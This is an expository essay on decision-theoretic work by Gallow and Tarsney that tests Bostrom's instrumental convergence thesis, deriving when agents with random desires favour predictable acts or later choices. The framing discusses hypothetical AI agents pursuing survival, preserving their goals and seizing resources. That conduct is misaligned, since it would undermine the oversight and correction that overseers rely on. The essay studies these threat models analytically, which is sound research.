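# Leaving less to chance: why agents with random desires favour choices that settle outcomes themselves

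## What is the claim, and how can desires be random?

Instrumental rationality is the fitting of means to ends. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, normally takes the ends as given. Once a theorist has written down what an agent wants and believes, he can calculate which act she should choose. A few philosophers and computer scientists start instead with an agent whose ends nobody knows, and ask how much an observer can predict just from knowing that she pursues them rationally. On certain assumptions, such an agent leans towards acts with predictable results, and more often than not she would rather settle a matter herself later than have a random event settle it.

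A small decision tree illustrates most of the vocabulary. An agent starts at the left and has two options, *Later* and *Coin*. If she takes *Later*, she will choose between two outcomes, a and b, when the time comes. If she takes *Coin*, a fair coin toss will determine which of the two she gets.

```
                     ┌── a
      ┌── Later ── □ ┤
      │              └── b
   □ ─┤
      │              ┌── a   (probability 1/2)
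      └── Coin  ── ○ ┤
                     └── b   (probability 1/2)
```

The squares are choice nodes, where the agent decides which branch to follow. The circle is a chance node, where a random event with fixed probabilities decides. Each path ends in a world, a complete way things might turn out, described as finely as the model allows. For now the model has only two, very coarsely described worlds: in one she has a, in the other b. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the same conventions and adds the term "lottery" for a probability distribution over final outcomes. Every strategy (a specification of what the agent would do at each choice node) yields a lottery. Coin gives her a single lottery, half a and half b. Later gives her a choice of lotteries: a for certain, b for certain, or any mixture of the two if she randomises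 her own choice.

Her wants enter through a desire function, D, which gives each world a number. The better a world W satisfies her intrinsic desires, meaning what she wants for its own sake and not as a step to something else, the higher D(W). To evaluate an act A she averages D over the worlds, weighting each world by its probability given the act. The result is the act's expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) · D(W), summed over all worlds W

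P_A(W) is the probability of W on the supposition that she performs A. Causal and evidential decision theorists interpret that supposition differently, but both tell her to choose the act with the highest expected utility, and their disagreement makes no difference on this tree.

Suppose D(a) is 10 and D(b) is 4. Coin is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If she takes Later, she can foresee that she will pick a, so Later is worth 10. If the two numbers are swapped, she foresees picking b, and Later is still worth 10. The two options tie only if D(a) and D(b) are equal. The calculation for Later depends on her having the same desires at the second square and acting on them, which Tarsney assumes of all his agents.

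### Where the question arose

The question comes from a debate about machines, in which Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed two theses about artificial agents. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals would help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His leading example is survival, since an agent that still exists next year can work towards its goal then. Another is keeping its final goals unchanged, since a future self with different goals would not pursue the current ones. The others are better cognition, better technology and more resources. Bostrom credits Stephen Omohundro with two pioneering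 papers on the subject from 2008. In a 2014 book, Bostrom took the two theses together as grounds for thinking that existential catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

J. Dmitri Gallow tests the convergence thesis using decision theory in his 2024 paper *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose intrinsic desires we know nothing about, and asks what she will do. She might want as many digits of π as possible, a company's logo on the moon, or something that can't be described in English.

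Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom's wording combines. Resources or technology may well be valuable for Sia to have, but that doesn't settle whether it would be rational for her to pursue them. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him with his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the time it would take matters more to him than the money, and he might fail anyway. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, follows Gallow in making this distinction. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent's behaviour depends on her other options and what she would have to give up for each, so Gallow studies particular decisions, with the options and probabilities written out, and asks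 which option Sia's desires are likely to favour.

Gallow finds support for one item on Bostrom's list, desire preservation, at least in many simple decisions. He finds no general support for survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He also finds two tendencies that were not on the list, one towards acts that leave less to chance and the other towards acts that give Sia more choices later.

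### Two claims that are easy to run together

Both tendencies sound like a dislike of chance, and it is tempting to treat them as a single result. They need separate names.

The *predictability claim* is about one-off acts, where Sia does something and has no control over what happens next. Suppose she is choosing among several such acts, some with a nearly certain result and others whose possible results spread over many worlds. The claim is that the more predictable an act's result is, the more likely that act is to be the best option given her desires.

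The *later-choice claim* is that, in trees like the opening one, Sia will more often prefer an option whose result she will choose later to one whose result a chance event will determine.

Gallow proves that when Sia has just two one-off acts to choose from, a sure thing and a gamble, random desires favour each equally often. Predictability makes a difference only when there are three or more acts, whereas the later-choice claim is clearest with two options.

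The claims also differ in what the favoured option offers. To an observer who does not know what Sia wants, a sure thing is as likely to be the worst option as the best, and it looks no better on average than a gamble. A later choice does look better on average, because Sia will take whichever available world she prefers, and the better of two worlds is on average better than either one.

Sia knows her own desires, so she can tell whether Later will end in a or in b, and for her nothing is left to chance. An observer who doesn't know her desires can't tell, and for him the outcome is fifty-fifty, exactly as with the coin. The appeal of the later choice therefore doesn't depend on its being predictable from outside, and "leaves less to chance" refers to Sia's uncertainty, not the observer's.

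Gallow's own example of the second tendency is a game in which Sia can take today's prize and stop, or wait and choose from the prizes of later days. She compares one world with the best of many, and usually prefers the best of many. In the opening tree with the coin, which is not from Gallow, she compares the average of the coin's possible outcomes with the better of the outcomes she could choose. Gallow does not state the later-choice claim in his paper, but it is closely related to his result and rests on the same comparison with the best of several options.

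Both claims are about weak tendencies. When Gallow says that Sia has a bias towards an act on a menu of n acts, he means that the probability of her choosing it is above 1/n, not necessarily above one half. If she picks one of five acts a quarter of the time, she has a bias towards it, even though she usually does something else. He compares this to people picking a number between one and a billion. They favour round numbers, so they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but nobody should bet on 500,000,000. In summing up, he speaks of "better than even odds", but that is exact only for a choice between two options, where 1/n is one half. The opening tree is such a case, so there the later-choice claim does mean that Sia takes Later more often than not.

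### Drawing desires at random

Sia's desires are called random because the observer doesn't know what they are, not because anyone made her by lottery. He knows that she has some desire function but has no idea which, so he spreads his confidence over the candidates, and this spread is the prior over desires.

There are therefore two sets of probabilities, Sia's for the coin, which give each branch one-half, and the observer's prior over what Sia desires. When the observer works out how likely she is to take Later, he holds the tree and the coin fixed and lets her desires vary. Gallow doesn't assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, because he knows of no natural way to define the space of all possible decisions. Some of his results hold for every decision, and others hold only for this tree.

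The claim needs probabilities over desires because almost any choice is favoured by some possible desires. Gallow shows that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desire functions favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. An agent who wants only to end her own existence, for example, will not look after herself. Such examples don't refute a claim about what is likely, but that claim has to specify how likely different desires are, and an observer who only checks a few goals that come to mind will tend to think of human ones.

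Gallow counts Sia's desires as "sampled randomly" when the prior meets four conditions:

1. For each world, the distribution of D(W) is continuous. No single number has a positive probability of its own, and a density curve describes how the probability lies. (The exact requirement is absolute continuity.)
2. The expected value of D(W) is the same for every world. Call it μ. The observer has no reason to think that one world will suit Sia better than another.
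3. Each distribution is symmetric about μ. D(W) is as likely to lie at least some distance x above μ as to lie at least x below it.
4. The values at different worlds are independent. Learning how much Sia desires some worlds tells the observer nothing about how much she desires the others.

The main text of his paper lists only the last three. Continuity appears in the appendix, with the proofs. It ensures that exact ties between acts with different prospects have probability zero, so they can be ignored. Conditions 3 and 4 are the ones open to objection. Someone who wants one rare thing and is indifferent to everything else has desires that are far from symmetric, and people who like one world tend to like others that resemble it.

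The four conditions allow the spread to differ between worlds, so an observer could be sure that Sia is nearly neutral about one world and expect strong feelings, for or against, about another. For the predictability claim, Gallow adds a stronger assumption, which he calls being "sampled normally". It means that the value at each world is drawn independently from the same normal distribution (a bell curve). The distribution of any act's expected utility is then a bell curve too. The bell curve is a convenient choice, but nothing in the idea of ignorance favours it over other distributions.

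No uniform distribution exists over all the real numbers, though one might seem a more honest way to express knowing nothing. If the number line is divided into intervals of length one, a uniform distribution would have to give every interval the same probability. These probabilities would have to add up to exactly 1, because the probabilities of separate possibilities on a countable list must sum to the probability of the whole. If each interval's probability is greater than zero, say one in a million, then a million and one intervals already add up to more than 1. If it is zero, the total is zero. A theorist can give up the rule about countable sums, but then the probability that D(a) lies between minus a trillion and plus a trillion is zero, and the same is true for any other finite limits. That would be a strange way to describe anybody's desires. A normal distribution does cover the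 whole line, but it favours values near its centre.

So a uniform prior needs a scale with ends, usually 0 to 1. Multiplying all of an agent's desire values by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change her preferences between acts. For example, the agent with 10 for a and 4 for b makes the same choices as one with 1 and 0.4. If there are finitely many worlds, every desire function has a highest and a lowest value, so the observer can shrink and shift it to fit between 0 and 1 without excluding any pattern of preference. Tarsney confines utilities to this interval for the same reason.

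The scale leaves open how the probability should be distributed along it. One could rescale every desire function so that the best world scores exactly 1 and the worst exactly 0. The values would then no longer be independent, and in a model with two worlds, only which world ranks higher would be random. The more common method is to draw each world's value independently, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is also an assumption. It satisfies all four of Gallow's conditions, with μ at one half, though it is not what he calls sampling normally.

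Tarsney tries to use fewer assumptions, only those that ignorance itself seems to justify, and he arrives at three. First, the prior must be symmetric between outcomes. If it gives some probability density to an agent who values a at 0.9, b at 0.2 and c at 0.5, it must give the same density to an agent who assigns those three values in any other order. Second, it must not exclude any utility function in advance. With three outcomes, each utility function is a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, and every region of the cube that has volume must have nonzero probability. Third, it must give probability zero to universal indifference, where an agent values all outcomes equally, on the ground that something with no preferences hardly counts as an agent.

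Gallow and Tarsney use "symmetric" in different senses. Gallow uses it for the shape of the curve at a single world, with as much probability above the mean as below, while Tarsney uses it for the relation between outcomes, none of which gets special treatment. A prior on which nearly every outcome is worth close to nothing and a rare one is worth a great deal can be symmetric in Tarsney's sense, but it fails Gallow's third condition. Tarsney also doesn't require independence, which is Gallow's fourth condition. This allows an observer to suspect that Sia is either easy or hard to please without knowing which, so that learning she loves a would lead him to expect her to like b as well.

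Tarsney's assumptions are weaker than Gallow's in most respects that matter, but not in all, since Gallow's allow worlds with unequal spreads and Tarsney's do not. Tarsney's assumptions also support weaker conclusions. With them he can sometimes show that a random agent is more likely to take one branch than another, but not how much more likely. To calculate that, he would need a definite distribution, such as his example of independent uniform draws from 0 to 1.

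Neither Gallow nor Tarsney claims that real systems get their desires at random. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument, after noting that training an AI for a task might well make it want to perform that task. Tarsney says he has given no reason to regard the goals of actual future agents as random.

### Two worlds or four

In the opening tree, as described so far, Later can never do worse than Coin. The model distinguishes only a and b, so the agent cannot care how she came by them. People do care about that, which is why the later-choice claim reads "more often" instead of "always". For example, an umpire who has to settle which side bats first may not mind which side it is but care strongly that nobody can accuse her of favouritism, so she would much rather toss the coin.

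To include her, we need four worlds in the model: she picks a, she picks b, the coin gives her a, and the coin gives her b. Suppose D is 3 where she picks a, 2 where she picks b, and 8 in both worlds where the coin decides. Later is now worth 3 and Coin 8.

Gallow distinguishes small-world from grand-world decisions, terms he says he adapts loosely from the statistician Leonard Savage. A decision is a small-world decision if some world could result from either of two different acts, and a grand-world decision if no world could. The opening tree is a small-world decision when modelled with two worlds, since both Later and Coin can lead to a. It is a grand-world decision when modelled with four, because each world then includes how the outcome came about. The coin and the prizes are the same in both versions, so whether the decision is small-world or grand-world depends on how much the modeller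 includes in a world.

Gallow thinks the grand version is the right one for predictions about a real agent, since the real world leaves nothing out. Suppose Sia loves calculating digits of π and must decide whether to carry on or take a break and use humanity's atoms for something else. A small-world model might record only how many digits she ends up with. That would rule out the possibility that she would rather not stop calculating, and an observer who claims to know nothing about her desires can't rule that out. The distinction also matters to the argument for the predictability claim. In a grand-world decision, two acts have no worlds in common, so if the values at different worlds are independent, the expected utilities of the acts are too.

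On the four-world tree, the later-choice claim is a matter of probability rather than certainty. Sia compares the larger of her two values for picking with the average of her two values for the coin, and either can be greater. Tarsney describes the same structure in an appendix, where one act leads to a choice between two outcomes and the other to an even lottery over two different ones. An agent who prefers both of the lottery's outcomes to both of the others will take the lottery. Tarsney's conditions exclude no utility function, so such agents have a positive probability, and no one can be certain that a random agent will keep the choice for herself. Elsewhere he considers agents with feelings about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. He suspects that these feelings would undermine claims about what is certain but not claims about what is more likely. If the observer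 is truly ignorant, an aversion is no more probable than a liking.

The size of the remaining lean depends on the prior, and Gallow's four conditions are not quite enough to guarantee that there is one. For example, an observer might know that Sia's values for three of the worlds lie within 1 of μ, while her value for getting a from the coin is at least 100 away from μ and equally likely to be above or below it. The average for Coin is then always far above or far below the value of anything she could pick. Later therefore wins exactly half the time, and having two worlds to pick from doesn't make it more likely to win. This cannot happen if the values at every world have the same distribution.

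Independence looks odder on the four-world tree than it did in the list of conditions. The observer draws four separate numbers for Sia, one for each world. If he learns that she would be overjoyed to have a after picking it herself, he must still think that getting the same a from the coin is as likely to disappoint her as to please her.

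## In a single decision, is a predictable act more likely to be chosen than a gamble?

Gallow proves three theorems about one-off acts, Propositions 3, 4 and 5. Proposition 3 is the basis for the even split between two acts, and Proposition 4 for the predictability claim about three or more. Proposition 5 sets a minimum for how often any act is best. A maximum of one half also follows, which limits what we can conclude from the predictability claim.

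### Two acts

Suppose Sia can choose between a sure act that leads to world s and a coin toss that leads to h or t. The observer expects every world to have the same value, μ = 5, but Sia's desire function happens to assign 7 to s, 8 to h and 4 to t. The toss is worth 6 to her, so she prefers the sure act by one point. Now reflect each of her values in μ, moving it to the same distance on the other side of 5. The reflected agent assigns 3 to s, 2 to h and 6 to t. She values the toss at 4 and the sure act at 3, so she prefers the toss by one point.

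Every desire function D has a reflection of this kind, D\*(W) = 2μ − D(W). An act's probabilities add up to 1, so averaging over worlds gives EU\*(A) = 2μ − EU(A) for every act A. For any two acts it follows that

EU\*(A) − EU\*(B) = −[EU(A) − EU(B)]

Reflection therefore turns any preference for A over B into an equally strong preference for B over A. Under Gallow's conditions, the observer must also think a desire function and its reflection equally probable. The curve for each world is symmetric about μ, so each reflected value is as likely as the original. Since the values at different worlds are independent, the probability density of a whole desire function is the product of the densities of its values. Each desire function that favours A therefore has an equally probable reflection that favours B. If the two acts have different prospects, exact ties have probability zero, so each act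 is preferred with probability one half.

Gallow's own proof is more technical. He writes the difference between the two expected utilities as a sum over worlds, with each world's value (measured from μ) multiplied by P_A(W) − P_B(W). He then takes the characteristic function of this difference, a transform of its probability distribution that is real-valued exactly when the distribution is symmetric about zero. For a weighted sum of independent variables, the characteristic function is the product of the characteristic functions of the separate terms. Each of these is real here, so their product is too, and the difference is therefore symmetric about zero.

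Both proofs hold however an act's probabilities are divided, so the gamble may have two possible results or two million. The acts may share worlds, so the theorem holds in both small-world and grand-world decisions. The curves for different worlds may also have different widths.

Caution about gambles reflects a person's desires. Suppose someone refuses to stake £1,000 on a fair coin because losing the money would hurt her more than winning it would please her. In decision theory, this means that her desire function places the value of what she has now above the midpoint between the value of winning and the value of losing. An observer who knew this would predict that she will refuse. The observer in Gallow's model doesn't know it, and for all he can tell, the value of what she has now is as likely to be below the midpoint as above it.

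Proposition 3 also implies that a ranking of options by predictability is not "strictly instrumentally convergent" in Tarsney's sense. A ranking is strictly convergent if, on every prior that meets his three conditions, a random agent choosing between two options is more likely to take the higher-ranked one. Independent uniform draws from 0 to 1 meet both his conditions and Gallow's, so on that prior a sure act and a gamble are equally likely to be chosen. The ranking may also fail Tarsney's weaker test, which requires only that the higher-ranked option be at least as likely to be chosen as the other. Some of the priors he allows are not symmetric about their mean, and on those the gamble can be more likely to be chosen.

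### Three or more acts

For Proposition 4, Gallow assumes that Sia's desires are sampled normally, from a bell curve with standard deviation σ (a measure of its spread). The observer then asks how far Sia's expected utility for an act is likely to be from μ.

For a sure act the answer is simple, since her expected utility is just her value for one world, and its standard deviation is σ. For a coin toss she averages two values. Averaging brings the result closer to μ, because a high value at one world will often go with a lower value at the other. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is (½)²σ² + (½)²σ² = ½σ², so the standard deviation is about 0.71σ. For a gamble with four equally likely results it is 0.5σ. In general,

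variance of EU(A) = σ² · Σ P_A(W)²

The square root of that sum of squared probabilities is the magnitude of the act, which Gallow writes ‖P_A‖. The standard deviation of Sia's expected utility for an act is therefore σ times the act's magnitude.

Gallow explains magnitude geometrically. With three worlds, an act's three probabilities are the coordinates of a point in space, and the act's magnitude is that point's distance from the origin. The possible acts lie on a triangle whose corners are the sure acts, each with magnitude 1. The point nearest the origin is the triangle's centre, where each world has probability one third and the magnitude is about 0.58.

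The squared magnitude is also the probability that two independent runs of the same act end in the same world. Both runs end in W with probability P_A(W) × P_A(W), and adding this up over the worlds gives the squared magnitude. Two runs of a sure act always match, two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, and two rolls of a fair die match one time in six. In Gallow's sense, an act leaves more to chance the less likely two runs of it are to match.

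This measure can differ from a more casual idea of predictability. Suppose an act has a 60 per cent chance of leading to one world and a 4 per cent chance of leading to each of ten others. Its most likely result is more likely than either side of a fair coin. But two runs of the act would have the same result only 37.6 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the coin, so the coin leaves less to chance by Gallow's measure. The measure also doesn't depend on how much the possible worlds differ, so two nearly identical results count as two.

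Now give Sia three acts: one with a sure result, one with two equally likely results and one with four. Treat this as a grand-world decision, so that the acts have no worlds in common, seven worlds in all. For three acts under a normal prior there is an exact formula. If an act has magnitude a and its two rivals have magnitudes b and c, then

probability that it is best = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π, where ρ = a² / √((a² + b²)(a² + c²))

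Here ρ is the correlation between the act's lead over one rival and its lead over the other. For the sure act, ρ = 1 / √(1.5 × 1.25) ≈ 0.730, which has an arcsine of about 0.819 radians, so the probability is about 0.380. This table also includes the results of the same calculation for the other acts.

| Act | Magnitude | Best | In the middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sure result | 1 | 38.0% | 23.9% | 38.0% |
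| Two equally likely results | 0.707 | 32.8% | 34.4% | 32.8% |
| Four equally likely results | 0.5 | 29.2% | 41.7% | 29.2% |

Gallow illustrates Proposition 4 with three bell curves of different widths and reports that Sia has about a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of choosing the corresponding acts. The figures in the table round to the same percentages.

Each act is worst exactly as often as it is best, since reflecting Sia's desires reverses her whole ranking. The acts differ in how often they rank in the middle. The sure act does so less often than the four-way gamble, and is both best and worst more often than any other act. With only two acts there is no middle place, so predictability makes no difference.

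However, if an observer asked a large number of random agents to choose between only the sure act and the four-way gamble, they would split evenly. If he offered them all three acts, about thirteen would take the sure act for every ten who took the four-way gamble. Proposition 4 is about how often agents choose an act from all those available, not how often they prefer it to one alternative.

### A gap in the proof, and a repair

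Gallow's printed proof of Proposition 4 contains a false step, although the theorem is true for three or more acts. Take an act A of magnitude a, with rivals of magnitudes b₂, b₃ and so on up to bₙ. Let x be Sia's expected utility for A, measured from μ in units of its own standard deviation. Write φ(x) for the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(y) for the probability that a draw from that curve falls below y. For a given x, A beats rival i with probability Φ(ax/bᵢ). The rivals are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and

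probability that A is best = ∫ φ(x) · Φ(ax/b₂) · Φ(ax/b₃) · … · Φ(ax/bₙ) dx

where the integral runs over all x, negative and positive. Gallow points out that Φ is an increasing function and infers that every factor grows when a does. That is right for positive x. For negative x, a larger a makes ax/bᵢ more negative, so the factor shrinks. If Sia dislikes what A would bring about, making its value more extreme only pushes it further below its rivals.

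Another problem with the inference is that it doesn't depend on the number of acts. If it were valid, it would also show that the more predictable of two acts is more likely to be chosen, which Proposition 3 rules out.

To repair the proof, pair each positive x with −x. The bell curve has the same height at both, and Φ(−y) = 1 − Φ(y). If pᵢ stands for Φ(ax/bᵢ) with x positive, every pᵢ lies between one half and 1, and the integral becomes

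∫ φ(x) · [p₂p₃…pₙ + (1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…(1 − pₙ)] dx, over positive x only

With two acts, each has only one rival, so the bracket is p₂ + (1 − p₂), which equals 1 for any magnitudes. The positive half of the bell curve has an area of one half, so the probability of choosing either act is one half, as expected.

With three acts the bracket is p₂p₃ + (1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). If both p's are 0.6 at some x, the bracket is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If A becomes more predictable and both p's rise to 0.7, it is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. A gains 0.13 in the cases where Sia likes its result and loses 0.07 in the cases where she dislikes it. In general, a small rise in one pᵢ raises the first product in proportion to the other p's and lowers the second in proportion to the other (1 − p)'s. Every p is greater than one half, so the gain exceeds the loss at every positive x, and the integral grows with a.

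The repaired theorem compares an act with a more predictable version of itself while its rivals stay the same. The predictability claim compares different acts on one menu, so it needs one more step, which the same formula supplies. If a rival's magnitude rises, its pᵢ falls, and so does A's chance of being best. Two acts of equal magnitude on a menu of three or more are equally likely to be best. Making one of them chancier lowers its magnitude, so its probability of being best drops and the other's rises. On any such menu, then, acts with greater magnitude are more likely to be best. Unless all the magnitudes are equal, the most predictable act has a better than 1/n chance, which is what Gallow means by a bias. In the three-act example, it is the only act with a bias in its favour, since the coin toss has a 32.8 per cent chance, just short of one third.

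### A floor and a ceiling

An act is best for Sia only if it beats every other act, so it can't be best more often than it beats any one of them. By Proposition 3, it beats each of them half the time. So in a one-off decision with random desires, no act has more than a one-half chance of being best. This limit doesn't depend on the bell curve or the number of acts, and it holds whether or not the acts share worlds.

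Gallow's Proposition 2 shows that, for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many desire functions make that act the unique best. For example, Sia might value every world the act can lead to at 1 and every other world at 0. Proposition 5 shows that when such a decision has n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, which is 25 per cent with three acts and 12.5 per cent with four.

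The proof compares A with the other n − 1 acts one at a time. A has a higher expected utility than the first with probability one half. If it does, that is some evidence that Sia values A's possible results highly, so the probability that A also beats the second is at least one half. The first result is otherwise irrelevant to the second comparison, because the acts' expected utilities are independent in a grand-world decision. Each further win likewise cannot lower A's chances in the remaining comparisons. The probability that A beats every other act is therefore a product of n − 1 probabilities, each at least one half, so it is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Like the ceiling, this lower bound requires only Gallow's conditions for random sampling, not the bell curve.

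The formula for three acts gives an act a probability of being best of exactly one quarter when its leads over its two rivals are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and one half when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). Under a normal prior, acts can come close to either limit. A gamble over a hundred equally likely worlds has an expected utility that stays close to μ. Against two sure acts, it is best roughly when Sia's values for both of their results fall below μ, which happens one time in four. The gamble's exact probability of being best is 25.2 per cent. If a single sure act competes with two such gambles, their expected utilities both lie near μ, so the sure act is best roughly when its value is above μ. Its exact probability of being best is 47.8 per cent. Adding rivals or making them more diffuse cannot raise that probability above one half.

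As the number of acts grows, the floor falls quickly while the ceiling stays the same. With ten acts, the floor is 1 in 512, compared with an even share of 1 in 10.

Proposition 4 alone therefore does not imply that Sia is more likely than not to take the predictable act. With two acts, her chance of taking it is exactly one half, and with three or more it is at most one half. In the three-act example, the sure act is her most likely choice, but there is a 62% chance that she takes one of the other two.

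The ceiling applies to single acts, but someone might want to know how likely Sia is to take any of the sure acts. A reader made a similar point about Gallow's online draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, using two imagined plans, each a million steps long. One plan makes only small edits to the world, while the other starts by improving technology so that all the later edits are larger. By Proposition 3, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either plan. But comparing two particular plans doesn't rule out that nearly all the plans that turn out best begin with the improvement. In the same exchange, Gallow said that an agent is more likely to choose a plan of the second sort because there are more of them, but less likely to because they are less predictable. He had no idea which effect would be larger in the reader's case.

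The point also holds for one-off acts. Suppose Sia has two sure acts and two coin tosses, all leading to different worlds. Under a normal prior, each sure act is best 28.1 per cent of the time and each toss 21.9 per cent. One of the sure acts is therefore best about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if predictability made no difference, since sure acts make up half the menu. If a third toss replaces one of the sure acts, Sia takes one of the tosses about 70 per cent of the time. The probability that she chooses an act of a given kind therefore depends largely on how many acts of that kind are on the menu.

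### When sure acts cover every outcome

Gallow also describes a decision, Certain and Uncertain Acts, in which Sia will almost certainly avoid the gamble. For every world in the model, Sia has an act that is sure to bring it about. She also has one uncertain act, the gamble, which might bring about any of them. The gamble and the sure acts lead to the same worlds, so this is a small-world decision.

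The expected utility of the gamble is an average of Sia's values for the worlds, and an average is never greater than the largest number in it. So the gamble is never better than the sure act that leads to her favourite world. The two tie only if she values all the worlds equally, which has probability zero when her desires are random, so the observer can predict with probability 1 that she will not gamble.

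Proposition 3 still holds here. Against any one sure act, named in advance, the gamble wins half the time. Suppose there are three worlds, which Sia values at 10, 4 and 1, and the gamble gives each an equal chance. It is worth 5 to her, more than two of the sure acts but less than the third. For any desire function, the gamble's leads over the sure acts, weighted by the gamble's own probabilities, add up to zero:

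Σ P_B(W) · [EU(B) − D(W)] = 0

where B is the gamble. If some of these leads are positive, others must be negative, so it can never beat all the sure acts at once. The floor in Proposition 5 doesn't apply, because the acts share worlds and their expected utilities are not independent.

The smallest version has two worlds and three acts: take a, take b, or toss a fair coin to decide between them. The coin is never uniquely best. Each sure act is best exactly half the time, so both reach the upper limit here. The observer knows that Sia will take a sure act, but not which one.

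Gallow's confidence depends on the assumption that Sia doesn't care how she gets a or b. In the grand-world version, he says, she might prefer not to know the future, in which case she may choose the uncertain act over all the certain ones. If the model has four worlds, as in the umpire's case, and a normal prior, each certain act is best 34.8 per cent of the time and the coin is best 30.4 per cent of the time.

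## Why does her own later choice beat a chance event?

In the four-world decision just described, Sia could pick a, pick b, or let the coin decide. The opening tree offers the same possibilities, except that if she takes Later, she can wait until the second square to choose between a and b. To compare Later with Coin, she needs a single number for each, which she gets by working backwards from the ends of the tree.

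The teaching notes *Decision trees* reduce the method to two rules. A choice node is worth as much as its best branch, and a chance node is worth the average of its branches, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theorists call this folding back. In *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, Sarin and Wakker (1994) showed that an agent who folds back and doesn't care about the order of two successive chance events must satisfy the independence axiom, which says that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Sia maximises expected utility, so she satisfies the axiom and can use both rules.

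In the two-world model, if p is the coin's probability of giving a, the rules yield

Later = max[D(a), D(b)]

Coin = p · D(a) + (1 − p) · D(b)

Coin is worth a weighted average of D(a) and D(b), while Later is worth the larger of the two, so Coin can't be worth more than Later. If Sia prefers a, Later is worth (1 − p)[D(a) − D(b)] more than Coin, which is positive as long as the coin might give her b. She does better with Later unless she is indifferent between a and b. The same holds for any number of outcomes. As in Certain and Uncertain Acts, a continuous prior gives ties probability zero, so the observer can predict with probability 1 that she will take Later.

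### The exchange argument

With four worlds the certainty goes, since Sia may like the coin's worlds better than her own. Write X₁ and X₂ for her values for picking a and picking b, and Y₁ and Y₂ for her values for getting a and b from the coin. If the coin is fair, she takes Later when

max(X₁, X₂) > (Y₁ + Y₂) / 2

The umpire, with 3 and 2 for picking and 8 and 8 for the coin, takes Coin.

Suppose the observer draws all four values independently from one continuous distribution of any shape. To see why Later has the better odds, first imagine that Coin also led to a choice node, so that Sia could pick whichever way she went. She would then compare the better of X₁ and X₂ with the better of Y₁ and Y₂. Every agent who takes Later has a counterpart with the two pairs exchanged, who takes Coin. The umpire's counterpart, for example, has 8 and 8 for picking and 3 and 2 for the coin. An agent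 and her counterpart are equally probable because all the values come from the same distribution, so Sia would take Later with probability one half.

When a coin flip replaces her choice between Y₁ and Y₂, Coin's value drops from the larger of the two to their average, while Later's value stays the same. No agent who chose Later has a reason to switch, but some who chose Coin do. For example, an agent might value the outcomes under Later at 6 and 1, and those under Coin at 7 and 2. She would choose Coin if she could pick the 7, but an even chance of 7 or 2 is worth only 4.5 to her, so she chooses Later and picks the 6. Such agents have positive probability under any continuous distribution, so agents choose Later more than half the time.

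The proof that two one-off acts split evenly works by reflecting each value in the mean, so it needs a distribution that is the same on both sides of the mean. Exchanging the pairs moves values between worlds without altering them, so it also works with a lopsided distribution. The argument does require the observer to treat the four worlds alike, which Gallow's conditions don't guarantee because they let the spread differ from world to world. The values needn't be independent, because the exchange works whenever the prior meets Tarsney's symmetry condition, that it stays the same when the worlds trade places.

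The argument also holds for a biased coin, because a weighted average can't exceed the maximum. The number of outcomes matters more. Suppose Sia can choose among m outcomes, while the chance event ranges over n others. Each of the m + n outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the best is one of hers with probability m/(m + n), and whenever it is, she prefers to choose. The probability that she prefers to choose is therefore at least m/(m + n). This lower bound is 1/2 or more if she has at least as many outcomes as the chance event, but only 1/6 if she has two and the chance event has ten.

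Some priors favour the chance event when it selects among ten worlds and Sia's own later choice is between only two. Suppose each world independently has a one-in-ten chance of being worth about 1 to her and is otherwise worth almost nothing. The ten-way draw includes at least one good world about 65 per cent of the time, while her own two worlds include one only 19 per cent of the time. When neither of her own worlds is good, even a one-in-ten chance of a good world is worth more to her, so she takes the draw about 60 per cent of the time overall.

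### How often does she choose for herself?

Tarsney leaves exact probabilities to future research, but they can be derived in a few lines if the draws are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose a chance event is worth t to Sia. She prefers it to her own choice of two only if both X₁ and X₂ fall below t, which has probability t². She therefore prefers Later with probability 1 − t². Since t depends on her desires, the observer has to average t² over its possible values.

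The average of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. The mean of t is one half. A single uniform draw has variance 1/12, so by the formula for the variance of an act's expected utility, t has variance M/12, where M is the sum of the squared probabilities that the chance event gives to its worlds (the square of its magnitude). So

probability that a choice of two wins = 1 − 1/4 − M/12 = 3/4 − M/12

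For a fair coin, M is one half and the result is 17/24, or 70.8 per cent. For a coin that lands one way 90 per cent of the time, M is 0.82 and the result is 68.2 per cent.

Under a normal prior, Sia prefers a later choice between a and b to a fair coin 69.6 per cent of the time. In the previous section, where picking a, picking b and tossing the coin were three separate acts, the coin was best 30.4 per cent of the time. In every other case one of the two picks is best, so Sia takes Later.

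The later choice has two advantages here. It gives Sia the better of two outcomes, while the coin gives her only an average. We can isolate the first advantage by replacing the coin with a single sure outcome. Sia then has three independent values, two for the outcomes she can choose between later and one for the sure outcome, and each is equally likely to be the largest. The later choice therefore wins two times in three, whatever continuous distribution the values come from.

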